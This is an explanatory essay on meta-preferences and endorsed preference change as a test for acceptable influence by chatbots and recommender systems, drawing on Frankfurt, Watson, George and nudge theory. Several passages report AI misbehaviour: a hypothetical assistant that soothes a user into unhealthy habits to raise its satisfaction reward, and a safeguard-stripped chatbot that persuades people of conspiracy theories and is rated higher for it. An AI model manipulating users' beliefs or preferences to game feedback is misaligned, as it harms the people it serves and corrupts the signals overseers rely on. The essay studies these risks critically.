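# Meta-preferences and endorsed preference change as a test for acceptable influence on people

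## What meta-preferences are and why influence on people needs a test

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. A smoker who wishes cigarettes did not appeal to her has one, and so does a student who wishes he enjoyed reading more. Philosophers have written about such attitudes since the early 1970s, mainly to explain free will and what makes a desire a person's own. AI researchers took them up because chatbots and recommender systems (the algorithms that pick what a person sees next on a platform) change the people who use them, and many of these systems are trained on clicks, ratings and other feedback from those people. A system can therefore get better feedback by serving what its users want or by changing what they want. Some of these changes are welcome and others look like manipulation. One proposal for telling them apart is to ask what people think, or would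 think, of the change in themselves.

Asking people whether they are satisfied is a poor way to test whether an AI's influence on them was acceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises it more than constant encouragement does. So the assistant soothes her and supports a routine of fast food, and Alice ends up truly content. The Alice who made the original request might find this horrifying. Now suppose the assistant had instead coaxed her into liking vegetables and losing her taste for burgers, and she was again content. Her satisfaction score could be just as high in both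 cases, because the assistant would have changed her tastes before she gave it.

An experiment with real users supports the same conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The first of their four studies had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Yet participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot higher than the other group did, both for the strength of its arguments (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and for telling them something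 new (6.15 versus 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased.

The study measured changes in belief, and participants gave their ratings before they learned of the deception, so it does not directly test preference change. It also does not show that every chatbot will do this on request, since GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Costello and colleagues suggest that the ratings were higher because people had picked theories they found half credible, so a chatbot that argued for those theories was agreeing with its user. If that is right, ratings are an even worse guide, because people will reward agreement whether or not the claim is true.

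Many platforms rely more on what users do than on what they report. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified ranking formula for social media. It adds the probability of a like, three times the probability of a comment, ten times the probability of a share and four times the expected viewing time, then subtracts penalties for likely clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. No term measures whether a user who shares a post wishes she would stop sharing posts like it. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate their users' "second-order desires" by relying on such behavioral signals.

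### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced that term in a 1971 essay on free will and what it is to be a person. Course notes from Pomona College give the essay's definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt used the word "will" only for the first-order desire that moves someone to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

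Frankfurt used the example of a doctor who treats addicts to distinguish wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. The doctor wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he does not want the craving to lead him to take it. He has a second-order desire to crave the drug, but no second-order volition that the craving be his will.

Frankfurt's best-known example is a set of three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and wants not to want it, and when he gives in to the craving, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him. The wanton addict has cravings too, perhaps conflicting ones, but it never occurs to him to care which prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. On Frankfurt's account, his will is not free, because he would crave the drug whatever he thought about it, but he still takes it of his own free will, because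 he wants that desire to move him.

All three take the drug, so a record of their behaviour alone would be the same for each. Similarly, a recommender that records only clicks would collect much the same data from three people who watch the same videos until two in the morning, however they feel about the habit.

A wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, has no meta-preferences for a test to consult. Most people are probably wantons about many of their smaller tastes. Asking people about their meta-preferences can also create those preferences. Brown imagines a dissatisfied lawyer who endorses her desire to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself working as a lawyer. The Pomona College notes raise the case of someone whose upbringing brought his desires and volitions into agreement. An AI system might do the same by changing what a person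 wants or what she wants to want.

Frankfurt wrote about desires, while the literature on AI is mostly about preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that psychologists use "desire" for an attitude to a single thing and "preference" for a comparison between alternatives. Little in the addict example depends on this distinction, so the example carries over directly to preferences.

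### Three kinds of meta-preference

People who say they are unhappy about a preference may mean different things. One is that they dislike a preference they have now. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, use the term "guilty pleasure" for enjoying a certain film and wishing you didn't, and "guilty hatred" for disliking exercise and disliking that about yourself. Franklin and colleagues give the more serious example of people who have racist or sexist instincts and would rather not have them.

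A preference about one's future preferences is different from approval or disapproval of a current one. Ashton and Franklin call it a conative preference, and report that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them more, out of a sense of missing a whole cuisine. They observe that people need not want to lose their guilty pleasures. A woman may think reality television is beneath her and still want to go on loving it. A recommender that weaned her off it because she was embarrassed would be acting on a preference she doesn't have. People can also want new tastes without disapproving of their current ones, as when a teenager is happy with his love of pop music but hopes to love opera at forty.

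Ashton and Franklin consider it bad for a recommender to change someone's preferences against her wishes for her future self, or to block a change she wants. By that standard, a system that left everyone's tastes unchanged could still fail some of its users, including the mushroom-hater.

People also care how the change happens. Franklin and colleagues call this a preference-change preference, and argue that a person may object to the route even when she arrives at a preference she approves of. Someone who wants to like mushrooms might welcome a month of good recipes and be appalled to learn that her feed had been pairing pictures of mushrooms with faces she finds attractive. She ends up liking mushrooms either way. Pace can matter too. *Constructive Alignment*, a paper from *Constructive Alignment* (2026), 

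treats as a meta-preference the view that a system should shift a person's preferences only so far in total, and only so fast at any one step.

So asking only "do you approve?" combines several questions. The mushroom-hater approves of the result but may reject the method, and the reality television fan disapproves of her taste but wants to keep it. When someone endorses a change, it matters which of these things she is endorsing and whether she endorses it before the change, after it, or only under ideal conditions for reflection.

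### A model of a person whose preferences can change

Engineers usually describe a decision-making system with a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system's task is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function stands in for what the person wants, and it never changes.

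Carroll and colleagues drop that last assumption. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, the person is in some evaluative state at each step, and the system's actions can alter that state as well as the outside world. A person in a different evaluative state may score the very same step differently. In symbols, the model is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world, and A the set of actions.
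- Θ is the set of evaluative states. Each member θ covers everything about the person that affects how they evaluate outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in state θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person in state θ gives to a step from s to s′ by way of action a.

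θ is broad because the available methods for learning what people want are crude. They register a click on clickbait as a liking for clickbait, and they cannot cleanly separate a taste from a mood or a mistaken belief. Carroll and colleagues accordingly treat R_θ as whatever a good learning method would report about the person in that state, with no claim that it captures their "true" values. On this reading, the shifts in conspiracy belief among the chatbot users were changes in θ.

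R_θ also covers steps that take place while the person is in another state. The Alice who wants to be healthy can score a future in which she happily eats burgers every day, and so can the later Alice. Without this, the model could not represent their disagreement.

To say that a system influenced someone, one needs something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use a do-nothing baseline: a policy, π_noop, that always takes an inactive action. Under it the person's evaluative states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on follow some probability distribution, which describes how the person would have developed anyway. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

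P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every policy that is best by that objective. If even one of those policies leaves the person's development as it was, there is no incentive in this sense.

The definition of an influence incentive does not depend on intention. An objective that rewarded a system for acting at random would create an influence incentive wherever random actions happened to change people. Nor does the definition depend on whether the influence is good, so a successful tutor or therapy chatbot may well meet it. Its weak point in practice is the baseline, because it is often unclear what "doing nothing" means for a product designed to show people things. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues had to pick ordinary news as the inactive choice, which they concede was somewhat arbitrary.

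### Bob and the conspiracy content

Their simplest example has one person, Bob, with two possible evaluative states, natural and influenced. He starts in the natural state, and the outside world never changes. At each step the system either shows Bob conspiracy content, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or does nothing, which puts him in the natural state.

Natural Bob values a step on which the system shows him the content at −100, and influenced Bob values it at +100. The values for doing nothing follow from a companion example about a woman called Diana, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's and for which they print all four numbers. Carried over, they give:

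| | System does nothing | System shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's values | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's values | −100 | +100 |

Each row applies at every step, whichever state Bob is in. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracies, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops being one.

No policy is best by both natural Bob's and influenced Bob's values. Suppose the system runs for n steps and shows the content on k of them. Natural Bob's values give a total of 10(n − k) − 100k, or 10n − 110k, so each showing lowers the total by 110 and the best k is zero. Influenced Bob's values give 100k − 100(n − k), or 200k − 100n, so each showing raises the total by 200 and the best k is n. Over ten steps, never showing the content scores 100 for natural Bob and −1,000 for influenced Bob, while always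 showing it scores −1,000 and 1,000. Splitting the steps evenly scores −450 and 0.

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is optimal by every reward function the person could come to have. The ambiguity depends on the rewards involved, since if influenced Bob were indifferent to what he saw, doing nothing would be optimal by both his values and natural Bob's. With the rewards given here, someone has to choose whose values count. Scoring every step by influenced Bob's values creates an incentive to influence him, while scoring every step by natural Bob's does not.

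Most people will want to side with natural Bob because influenced Bob is the system's product. Diana's case makes it harder to turn that into a general rule. She is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana does not want the nudge, but energised Diana, who exists only because of it, wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. It is tempting to side with energised Diana even though the system produced her, but Carroll and colleagues caution that this could be paternalistic.

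Yet the four numbers and the transitions are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the model must treat the cases alike. It cannot protect natural Bob while also letting the trainer nudge Diana. If the two cases do deserve different answers, the reason lies in something the model leaves out, perhaps what Bob and Diana each think about becoming the person they would become. The reward functions in a DR-MDP score actions and states of the world but don't separately score the change from one evaluative state to another, which Carroll and colleagues list among the model's limitations. A tired Diana could score the nudge at −100 whether she wishes she felt like exercising or wants the trainer to leave her alone for good.

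## The view that a person's own meta-preferences should decide

Ashton and Franklin hold that whether it is acceptable to influence someone depends on what that person thinks of the change, so Diana could answer the question that her reward function leaves open. If she would like to be keener on exercise, the nudge helps her become someone she wants to be. If not, the trainer should not nudge her. The view can allow Diana's nudge and still rule out a system turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since he presumably has no wish to become one.

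Ashton and Franklin came to this view by criticising existing remedies for manipulation by recommender systems, which rely on causal analysis. Some of these remedies compare a user's preferences with what they would have been without the system, and others stop the system from using preference change as a means to its goal. Ashton and Franklin object that some users like the changes a system causes in them. They argue that causal analysis alone can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that the only way to do so is to learn what the user thinks of them.

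Suppose a recommender shows two office workers the same chess videos, and after a month both would rather watch chess than go out. The first had been hoping for a hobby, but the second had been trying to see more of her friends, so only the first has any reason to be pleased. An engineer could establish that the recommender caused both changes, measure their size and identify the videos responsible, but the results would be the same for each worker.

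Ashton and Franklin don't think manipulation has to be hidden, so a causal analysis that looked for something hidden or deceptive could miss some of it. On their view, a person can see exactly how a feed is influencing her and still be manipulated by it. They describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without her permission and in a way that reduces her autonomy. They contrast it with self-development, in which people set out to change themselves by learning or trying new things. On this account, a notice that a feed aims to keep people watching would not be enough, because people who had been told this would not thereby have given permission.

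To sort a person's attitudes, Ashton and Franklin use a table with four cells:

| | She likes the thing | She dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| She likes that about herself | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| She dislikes that about herself | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Clicks and viewing times can at best place someone in the left or right column, and more data of the same kind won't necessarily show which row they belong in. Franklin and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's formal result that, without normative assumptions, an observer cannot learn from behaviour both what a person prefers and how rational she is.

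A system built to please people is most likely to go wrong with righteous hatred, where a person hates something and is glad to hate it. Suppose a man finds racist jokes repellent and is glad that he does. A feed that gradually wore down his disgust would give him more to laugh at and might raise his satisfaction scores, but he would have become worse by his own standards. A system is more likely to be of help with a guilty hatred, such as that of a person who hates exercise and wishes he didn't, although even he may prefer to change without a machine's help.

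Ashton and Franklin also argue that meta-preferences are a more stable guide than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant on the corner may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. They allow for exceptions, such as a chronic illness that changes what a person wants to want. A stable target is useful to an engineer, but stability isn't evidence that an attitude is better, since people can be ashamed for years of things that do no harm.

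### Why a rival standard may need meta-preferences too

Philosophers and economists have often said that serving a person's interests means respecting her idealised preferences, the ones she would have with full information, careful reasoning, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues reply that these conditions are themselves a set of meta-preferences, which favour the preferences people have when they are calm and well informed. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they would reject these conditions. Whoever chooses the conditions has to decide which of a person's preferences should take priority, and Franklin and colleagues conclude that any ethics of preference change must include meta-preferences.

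The argument shows that someone has to choose the conditions, but not that the choice belongs to the person concerned. A philosopher could say that being informed is better than being misinformed whether or not anyone prefers it. The list of conditions would then rest on a claim about good reasoning, not on anyone's preferences. The argument is stronger against an engineer who writes the conditions into a product and presents them as neutral, because if they don't reflect the users' meta-preferences, they probably reflect the engineer's.

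Franklin and colleagues caution in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. For example, a man might adore football and occasionally think he ought to care about it less. A system that weaned him off it would take away one of the great pleasures of his life to satisfy a passing thought. The caveat is sensible, but it means that meta-preferences no longer decide the matter by themselves. Someone must weigh them against what the person likes now, and Franklin and colleagues give no formula for this. They do note that people have preferences about which of their conflicting preferences should win "and at what cost", so one could ask the football fan how much enjoyment, if any, he would give up.

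### Asking before the change

Ashton and Franklin say that if a recommender could predict how an item would change someone's preferences, it could ask her beforehand whether she was comfortable with that. They compare this to film classification, where a warning about violence or drug use lets viewers avoid films that would affect them in ways they don't want. They acknowledge that classifications describe a film's content and don't predict its effect on the viewer.

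A censor can watch a film and list its contents, but to get consent to a preference change, a platform has to predict what the change will be, which requires the kind of causal analysis that Ashton and Franklin call insufficient. It is also hard to find the right moment to ask. A single chess video changes almost nobody, but a thousand might, and by then the user has agreed to each one without considering their combined effect. A platform could instead ask about the direction of the change ("do you want to get more into chess?"), which would be closer to what people have meta-preferences about.

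*You Know What You Will Like* (2026) gives some idea of how users would respond to such questions. It compares members' guesses about films on MovieLens, a film-rating site, with the site's own signals. A member's guess about a particular film predicted her later rating better than all the site's signals combined, and adding the guess to those signals cut the forecasting error by a quarter. People evidently know things about their future reactions that their records don't contain. But members left most of the prompts unanswered, and those who were surest of their guesses were somewhat too optimistic. Predicting whether you will enjoy a film on Friday is also easier than predicting how a year of recommendations will change your taste.

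Ashton and Franklin also propose showing users what the system has learned about them. A recommender might infer from someone's viewing that she likes musicals from the 1970s. It could show her the films behind that inference and let her say whether the inference matches her broader preferences. If she says it doesn't, the system could treat the viewing as an anomaly rather than a change in taste.

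This method of finding out meta-preferences needs careful wording. Someone may truthfully confirm on the screen that she likes 1970s musicals, and then get more of them, although she wishes she liked them less. The system would have to ask both whether she has the preference and whether she wants it acted on or strengthened.

*CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that applies a related idea at scale. The system, measured on Instagram, lets people declare and steer their interests in plain language. It responded to 79.6% of newly declared interests, and in a sample of the recommendations it attributed to an interest, independent judging found 87.2% to be on topic. So a large platform can now act on what people ask for as well as on what they click. These figures measure how well the system follows requests, but not whether the requests expressed what people wanted to become or just what they felt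 like watching.

Ashton and Franklin don't expect consent to end manipulation, since a recommender could set about changing the meta-preferences themselves.

### Markets and unwanted tastes

The economist David George had made a similar case two decades earlier, without reference to AI. In *Preference Pollution*, George (2001) argued that markets shape people's tastes poorly by economists' own standard of efficiency, because they ignore people's desires about their desires. The book also discusses gambling, consumer credit, entertainment and sexual behaviour.

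*Unpreferred Preferences* (2001), an article by George, argues that markets create tastes people would rather not have because nobody has recognised property rights in a person's preferences. Suppose a lottery company can earn £5 a year by giving a man a taste for scratch cards, and he would pay £20 a year to be free of it. If he owned his tastes as he owns his garden, the company would have to buy his agreement, and it could not profitably offer enough. Because he has no such right, the company goes ahead, leaving the two of them together £15 a year worse off. The company is in much the same position as a factory that dumps waste in a river nobody owns, which is why George's book is called *Preference Pollution*.

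Markets also fail to supply tastes that people would like to have. A lasting love of running might be worth £20 a year to the man, but a running club that gave it to him could hardly charge him for the runs he took alone. George later argued in *Are Unpreferred Preferences Weak in Symbolic Content?* (2004) that markets produce too many preferences that people judge worse than the ones they replace, and too few that they judge better.

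Most economists who wrote about inner conflict modelled it as a struggle between a far-sighted self and a short-sighted one. George (1998), in *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, objected that such models justify restraining the later self only when that self has clearly lost the ability to act rationally. If the later self is also rational, one self gains and the other loses, and we cannot say whether the person is better off. Natural Bob and influenced Bob present the same problem. George instead treats the conflicting attitudes as belonging to one person at the same time. A man who wants to gamble but wishes he didn't is in conflict before anyone changes him, and if his desire to gamble fades, he gets something he wanted. George wrote in *Moving from the Empirically Testable to the Merely Plausible* (2014) that, on this approach, a change in preference can count as an "unequivocal"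 change in well-being.

The same essay describes how George came to doubt that more options always leave people at least as well off. He sometimes felt better with fewer, and reasoned that removing an option can change what a person wants, since people often stop thinking about things they can't see. If he is right, a recommender system could help some people by hiding things they would have clicked on. Hiding things could also do a lot of harm if the system wrongly predicted which tastes people wanted to lose.

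George openly relied on introspection. As an undergraduate he had become unhappy with psychology because it demanded testable propositions, and he thought economists had also become wary of introspective evidence. His argument explains why a market might give people tastes they dislike. It does not establish how often that happens, or whether people would be grateful to a company that served the tastes they wished they had.

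### What happens when a system serves ideal preferences

The largest test so far of that last question is a preregistered experiment with 6,488 participants by Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first showed 898 other people 52 social media posts of news articles. These people rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would "actually" want to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to, and indicated whether they would read it now or save it for later. The researchers used these data to train models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

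New participants then reacted to the 42 posts, and each was recommended one of the ten remaining articles. Khambatta and colleagues assigned people to get the article they would most actually want to read, the one they would most ideally want to read, or a random one. Both kinds of personal recommendation beat the random one on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed. For example, the ideal algorithm tended to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual algorithm tended to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

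Everyone read the recommended article in the end, whether or not they had chosen it. Apart from the percentages and the sum of money, the answers are on a seven-point scale:

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Recommendation was helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Recommendation would make me better off (before reading) | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Company has my best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
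| Would pay per month | 1.84 | 2.19 |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Reading it made me better off (after reading) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

So people given what they ideally wanted chose it less often and enjoyed it less, but thought it had done them more good. They also said they would pay about 19% more. This gives the meta-preference view some support that George lacked, since the users preferred a service that did not follow their strongest inclination. However, the difference in willingness to use the service again was small, and people did not have to pay the price they named.

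The experiment is weaker evidence on preference change, because each person read only one article and nobody checked whether their tastes shifted. The only one of the eleven preregistered predictions to fail was that people in the actual-preference group would be more likely to read similar articles in future. The "better off" ratings may also partly repeat people's answers to the question used in the algorithm, since someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions will probably say that an article on pensions did her good. Even so, the average rating after reading was 3.91, just below the middle of the scale.

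Khambatta and colleagues see another advantage in serving each person's own ideals. Policies that nudge people towards better choices usually need an official to decide what is better, and they apply that one answer to everyone. A system that learns individual ideals could steer one person towards retirement planning and another towards poetry. They doubt that companies will build such a system unprompted, because current business models profit from engagement. *Bonsai* (2025), which presents feeds built from users' stated intentions, reports that when Meta experimented in 2020 with partly chronological feeds, which rank less for engagement, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

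Newer studies let people describe the feed they want in words. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed in writing, and a system then used the descriptions to filter and rank real posts from the social network Bluesky. They randomly assigned participants either to an interview with a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the sorts of post that would help or spoil it, or to similar instructions with no interviewer.

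Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 23% were neutral and 29% preferred the earlier feed. Without the interviewer, preferences split almost evenly. The interview helped most when the first description had left out something specific to the person. Popowski and colleagues use the term "articulation gap" for the problem that people strongly want a feed of their own but don't foresee the choices involved, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a feed for light humour. Similarly, some users of *Alexandria* (2025), a tool for re-ranking feeds by values such as wisdom, worked out how the content they liked related to their values only after trying the controls and seeing the results.

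Most of these questions are about what a feed should contain. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, also asks about content. Participants had a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of content one coin or none. A person could produce that gap because she has a meta-preference, such as wishing she didn't enjoy gossip, but she could also produce it without one if she enjoys gossip and thinks two minutes a day is plenty.

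### The regress objection

Suppose a woman wants a cigarette, wishes she didn't, and also wishes she were less hard on herself about smoking. On the meta-preference view, an AI system should give special weight to her wish not to want the cigarette, because that wish is about another of her desires. By the same reasoning, her wish to be less hard on herself should outrank her wish not to want the cigarette, and she may have a further wish about that. If a desire has no authority without the support of a higher one, the higher one needs support too, and the series has no obvious end.

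Watson (1975) raised this objection against Frankfurt in *Free Agency*, asking whether someone couldn't also be a wanton about his second-order desires, having several and not caring which prevails. Second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to an inner conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Being higher in the hierarchy doesn't explain why they should count as more truly the person's own.

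Frankfurt anticipated this difficulty in his 1971 essay. He wrote that a person can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily, by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. Such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question about them remains. Watson objected that if a decisive commitment is just a refusal to go any higher, it is arbitrary. If it is something more, he argued, then the commitment rather than the hierarchy makes the desire her own. A person could commit herself directly to a course of action, such as giving up smoking, without first forming a desire about her desires.

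Frankfurt returned to the problem in a later essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness", with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures could go on checking the total forever, but she stops once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. That confidence gives her a reason to stop, so her decision isn't arbitrary. In the same way, a person can settle on a desire once she is confident that more reflection would not change her mind. She is wholehearted when her higher-order attitudes towards the desire no longer conflict.

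This is a good answer to the charge that stopping must be arbitrary, but it is less successful at explaining where the authority comes from. Repeatedly checking a sum gives evidence of its correct total, whereas it isn't clear what repeatedly checking a desire gives evidence of. If the woman keeps concluding on reflection that smoking isn't worth it, the authority seems to come from her judgement about what is worthwhile, which is close to Watson's own position. If she finds only that she would go on having the same wish, she has learned that the wish is stable, which could also be true of the wishes of a person brought up to despise herself.

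Ashton and Franklin can perhaps do without a full answer, because they want to know when a company may change someone, whereas Frankfurt wanted to say what makes a desire a person's own. It may be enough for them that the person has a view on the change and the company doesn't have a better claim to decide. Doctors likewise ask patients for consent without first establishing that their wishes express their deepest selves. But if a meta-preference is only one of the person's competing wants, it doesn't automatically override the others. The test then depends mainly on how to weigh them, which Franklin and colleagues leave open.

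### Valuing something and wanting to want it

Watson instead distinguishes what people want from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees no value in doing so. On Watson's account, people value the principles and ends that they would say make for a good life if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. They usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and their wishes about their own desires tend to follow from the answer. For example, someone who decides that it is worth staying sober will want her desire to stay sober to be the one she acts on.

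If Watson is right, asking people for their meta-preferences is often an indirect way of asking what they value. For example, Khambatta and colleagues asked, "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" This could be about the desires people would like to have, but most people probably took it to mean which articles were worth reading. If so, the results support serving people's values at least as much as serving their second-order desires. David Lewis later proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. If he is right, values and second-order desires hardly differ.

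The distinction also raises a problem for the bottom row of Ashton and Franklin's table. Watson describes a person brought up to think that divorce is always wrong. She still feels guilty at the thought of leaving her marriage, although she no longer sees any justification for staying. Her aversion comes from her upbringing and, like hunger, is not a judgement of hers. Guilt about a pleasure can have the same source. A woman whose family looked down on pop music may dislike her own taste for it but, if pressed, see nothing wrong with it. A system that mistook her guilt for a considered wish and moved her on to string quartets would be acting on her family's preferences.

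A person's answer can also depend on when she is asked. Watson observes that some desires colour a person's judgement while they last, so that what she wants seems worthwhile only as long as she wants it. While Diana is on the couch, she may sincerely say that exercise is overrated. Watson would advise asking her in a cool moment, but that is difficult for an app that people mostly open when they are bored or tired.

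Watson's account has its own difficulty with pleasures that people don't regard as especially worthwhile. A reality television fan may not value her evenings watching it much, but she still wants to keep her taste for it. Asking her directly what she prefers for her future self gets closer to what she wants than asking what she values.

### People whose meta-preferences are unsettled or in conflict

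Watson argues that everyone has to judge from some standpoint, but that a person may have more than one, and her standpoint may not be fully worked out. She may have conflicts she can't resolve and nothing to say on some matters. He suspects that when the split is severe enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none.

Milder splits are common. A surgeon with small children may wish as a mother that she cared less about her work, and as a surgeon that she cared more. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, a paper on how economists should model such people, distinguishes this kind of case, in which someone identifies with several roles or goals and alternates between them, from one in which a single preference changes over time and the person identifies with the change. Ashton and Franklin's consent question suits the second kind, but the surgeon would sincerely answer it one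 way at the hospital and another way at her children's bedtime.

A higher-order preference for consistency would not break the tie. Franklin and colleagues point out that people seem to want their ethical views to be consistent, and they treat this as a third-order preference. It gives the surgeon a reason to settle the conflict, but she could satisfy it equally well by no longer caring about one side or the other. Franklin and colleagues also report that people often resolve such conflicts differently depending on their circumstances, their company and how someone presents the issue, so whoever designs the consent screen may strongly influence the result.

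When someone has no view, the consent rule seems to imply that the system should not set out to change her. That is a reasonable default for deliberate influence, but it gives less guidance to a recommender that has to show her something, since whatever it shows may affect her tastes. The designer could press her for an answer, as the interviewer did in the study by Popowski and colleagues. That interview may have drawn out wishes that people already had, or it may have helped to form them, and the result is compatible with both. The difference hardly matters for choosing a feed, but it matters a lot if the answer is supposed to justify changing the person.

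Psychological research suggests that stating a preference can change it. After making a choice, people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that this happens most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. Someone who idly ticks a box in an app to say that she would like to become a runner may want it a little more as a result. If the app asks again a month later, she may give the same answer with more conviction.

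## Whether the person before or after the change should judge

Ashton and Franklin would ask people about a change before it happens. Economists and lawyers who study how governments influence citizens have more often relied on what people think afterwards. The two answers can conflict, as they do for Alice, who ends up content with a life that would have horrified her before the change.

### The "as judged by themselves" test

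The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed the best-known standard of this kind in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice, such as listing the salads first on a menu, that steers people without taking any option away. Thaler and Sunstein wrote that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". They accept that nudging is paternalistic, but want it to influence only how people pursue their own ends. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a nudge to a GPS device, which picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen.

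The phrase doesn't specify when the person judges. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes it to mean after the nudge and under ideal conditions. The test is whether she would approve of the nudge if she had all the evidence, as much time to think as she wanted, and made no mistakes in reasoning. This is hypothetical, so nobody has to ask her. Pettigrew adds that she must be glad to have been nudged, not only glad of what she chose. Someone who wants to make her own mistakes could be pleased with her pension and still resent being nudged into it.

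Sunstein sorts nudges into three kinds of case. In the easiest, the person already has a clear preference and the nudge helps them act on it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. Edna, a professor, thinks her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but doesn't get round to joining until the university starts enrolling staff automatically. Luke and Edna would approve of the nudge both before and after it, so it makes no difference when we ask them.

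Other nudges help people with self-control. Ted smokes and wishes he had never started, and he quits because he can't bear the graphic pictures that now appear on cigarette packets. He is much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and he too welcomes the nudge both before and after he quits.

The test is less useful when the nudge itself creates the preference. Mary's health insurer enrols her in its Bronze plan, which is cheap and covers less, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the insurer had put her in the expensive Gold plan, she would have liked that and not wanted to switch either, so both nudges pass. Sunstein concedes that the test can't choose between them, although it would still rule out a plan that Mary came to dislike. He would choose by looking directly at which plan makes her life go better, or at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose actively.

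Many of the changes that worry critics of recommender systems resemble Mary's case. If a feed gives someone a taste for gossip, they will probably say afterwards that they like it. Sunstein recognises this danger, citing the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero comes to love Big Brother. But Sunstein still thinks later approval matters a good deal, because it is evidence of how well people feel their lives are going.

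### Sugden's reply

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that "before" and "after" are the right terms. In *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’* (2017), a reply to Sunstein, he argues that people's preferences depend on context, and that a nudge changes the context in which someone chooses rather than replacing an old preference with a new one.

The disagreement is clearest in Sunstein's example of Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor stresses how much he has to lose without it, and he agrees to have it. If the doctor had stressed how much he had to lose by having it, he would have refused. Sunstein supposes that Thomas would be happy with either decision. Sugden imagines Thomas reading a website that stresses the risks shortly before the operation. Thomas may then wish he had refused. His later judgement therefore depends on how the facts are presented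 to him, so there is no single later judgement to consult.

The test can't restrain anybody unless it specifies which of those judgements counts. Sugden thinks Thaler and Sunstein have to rely on latent preferences, the stable preferences Thomas would supposedly reveal if he were fully informed and unbiased. In Sugden's view, psychology gives no reason to believe that people have such preferences underneath their errors.

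People's answers can depend on who asks, how, and when, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to check an AI's influence by asking users about it later. A chatbot that asks Alice whether she is happy with her new habits also chooses the wording and the moment. She might say yes to the assistant that has been soothing her and no to her doctor the next morning, and mean it both times.

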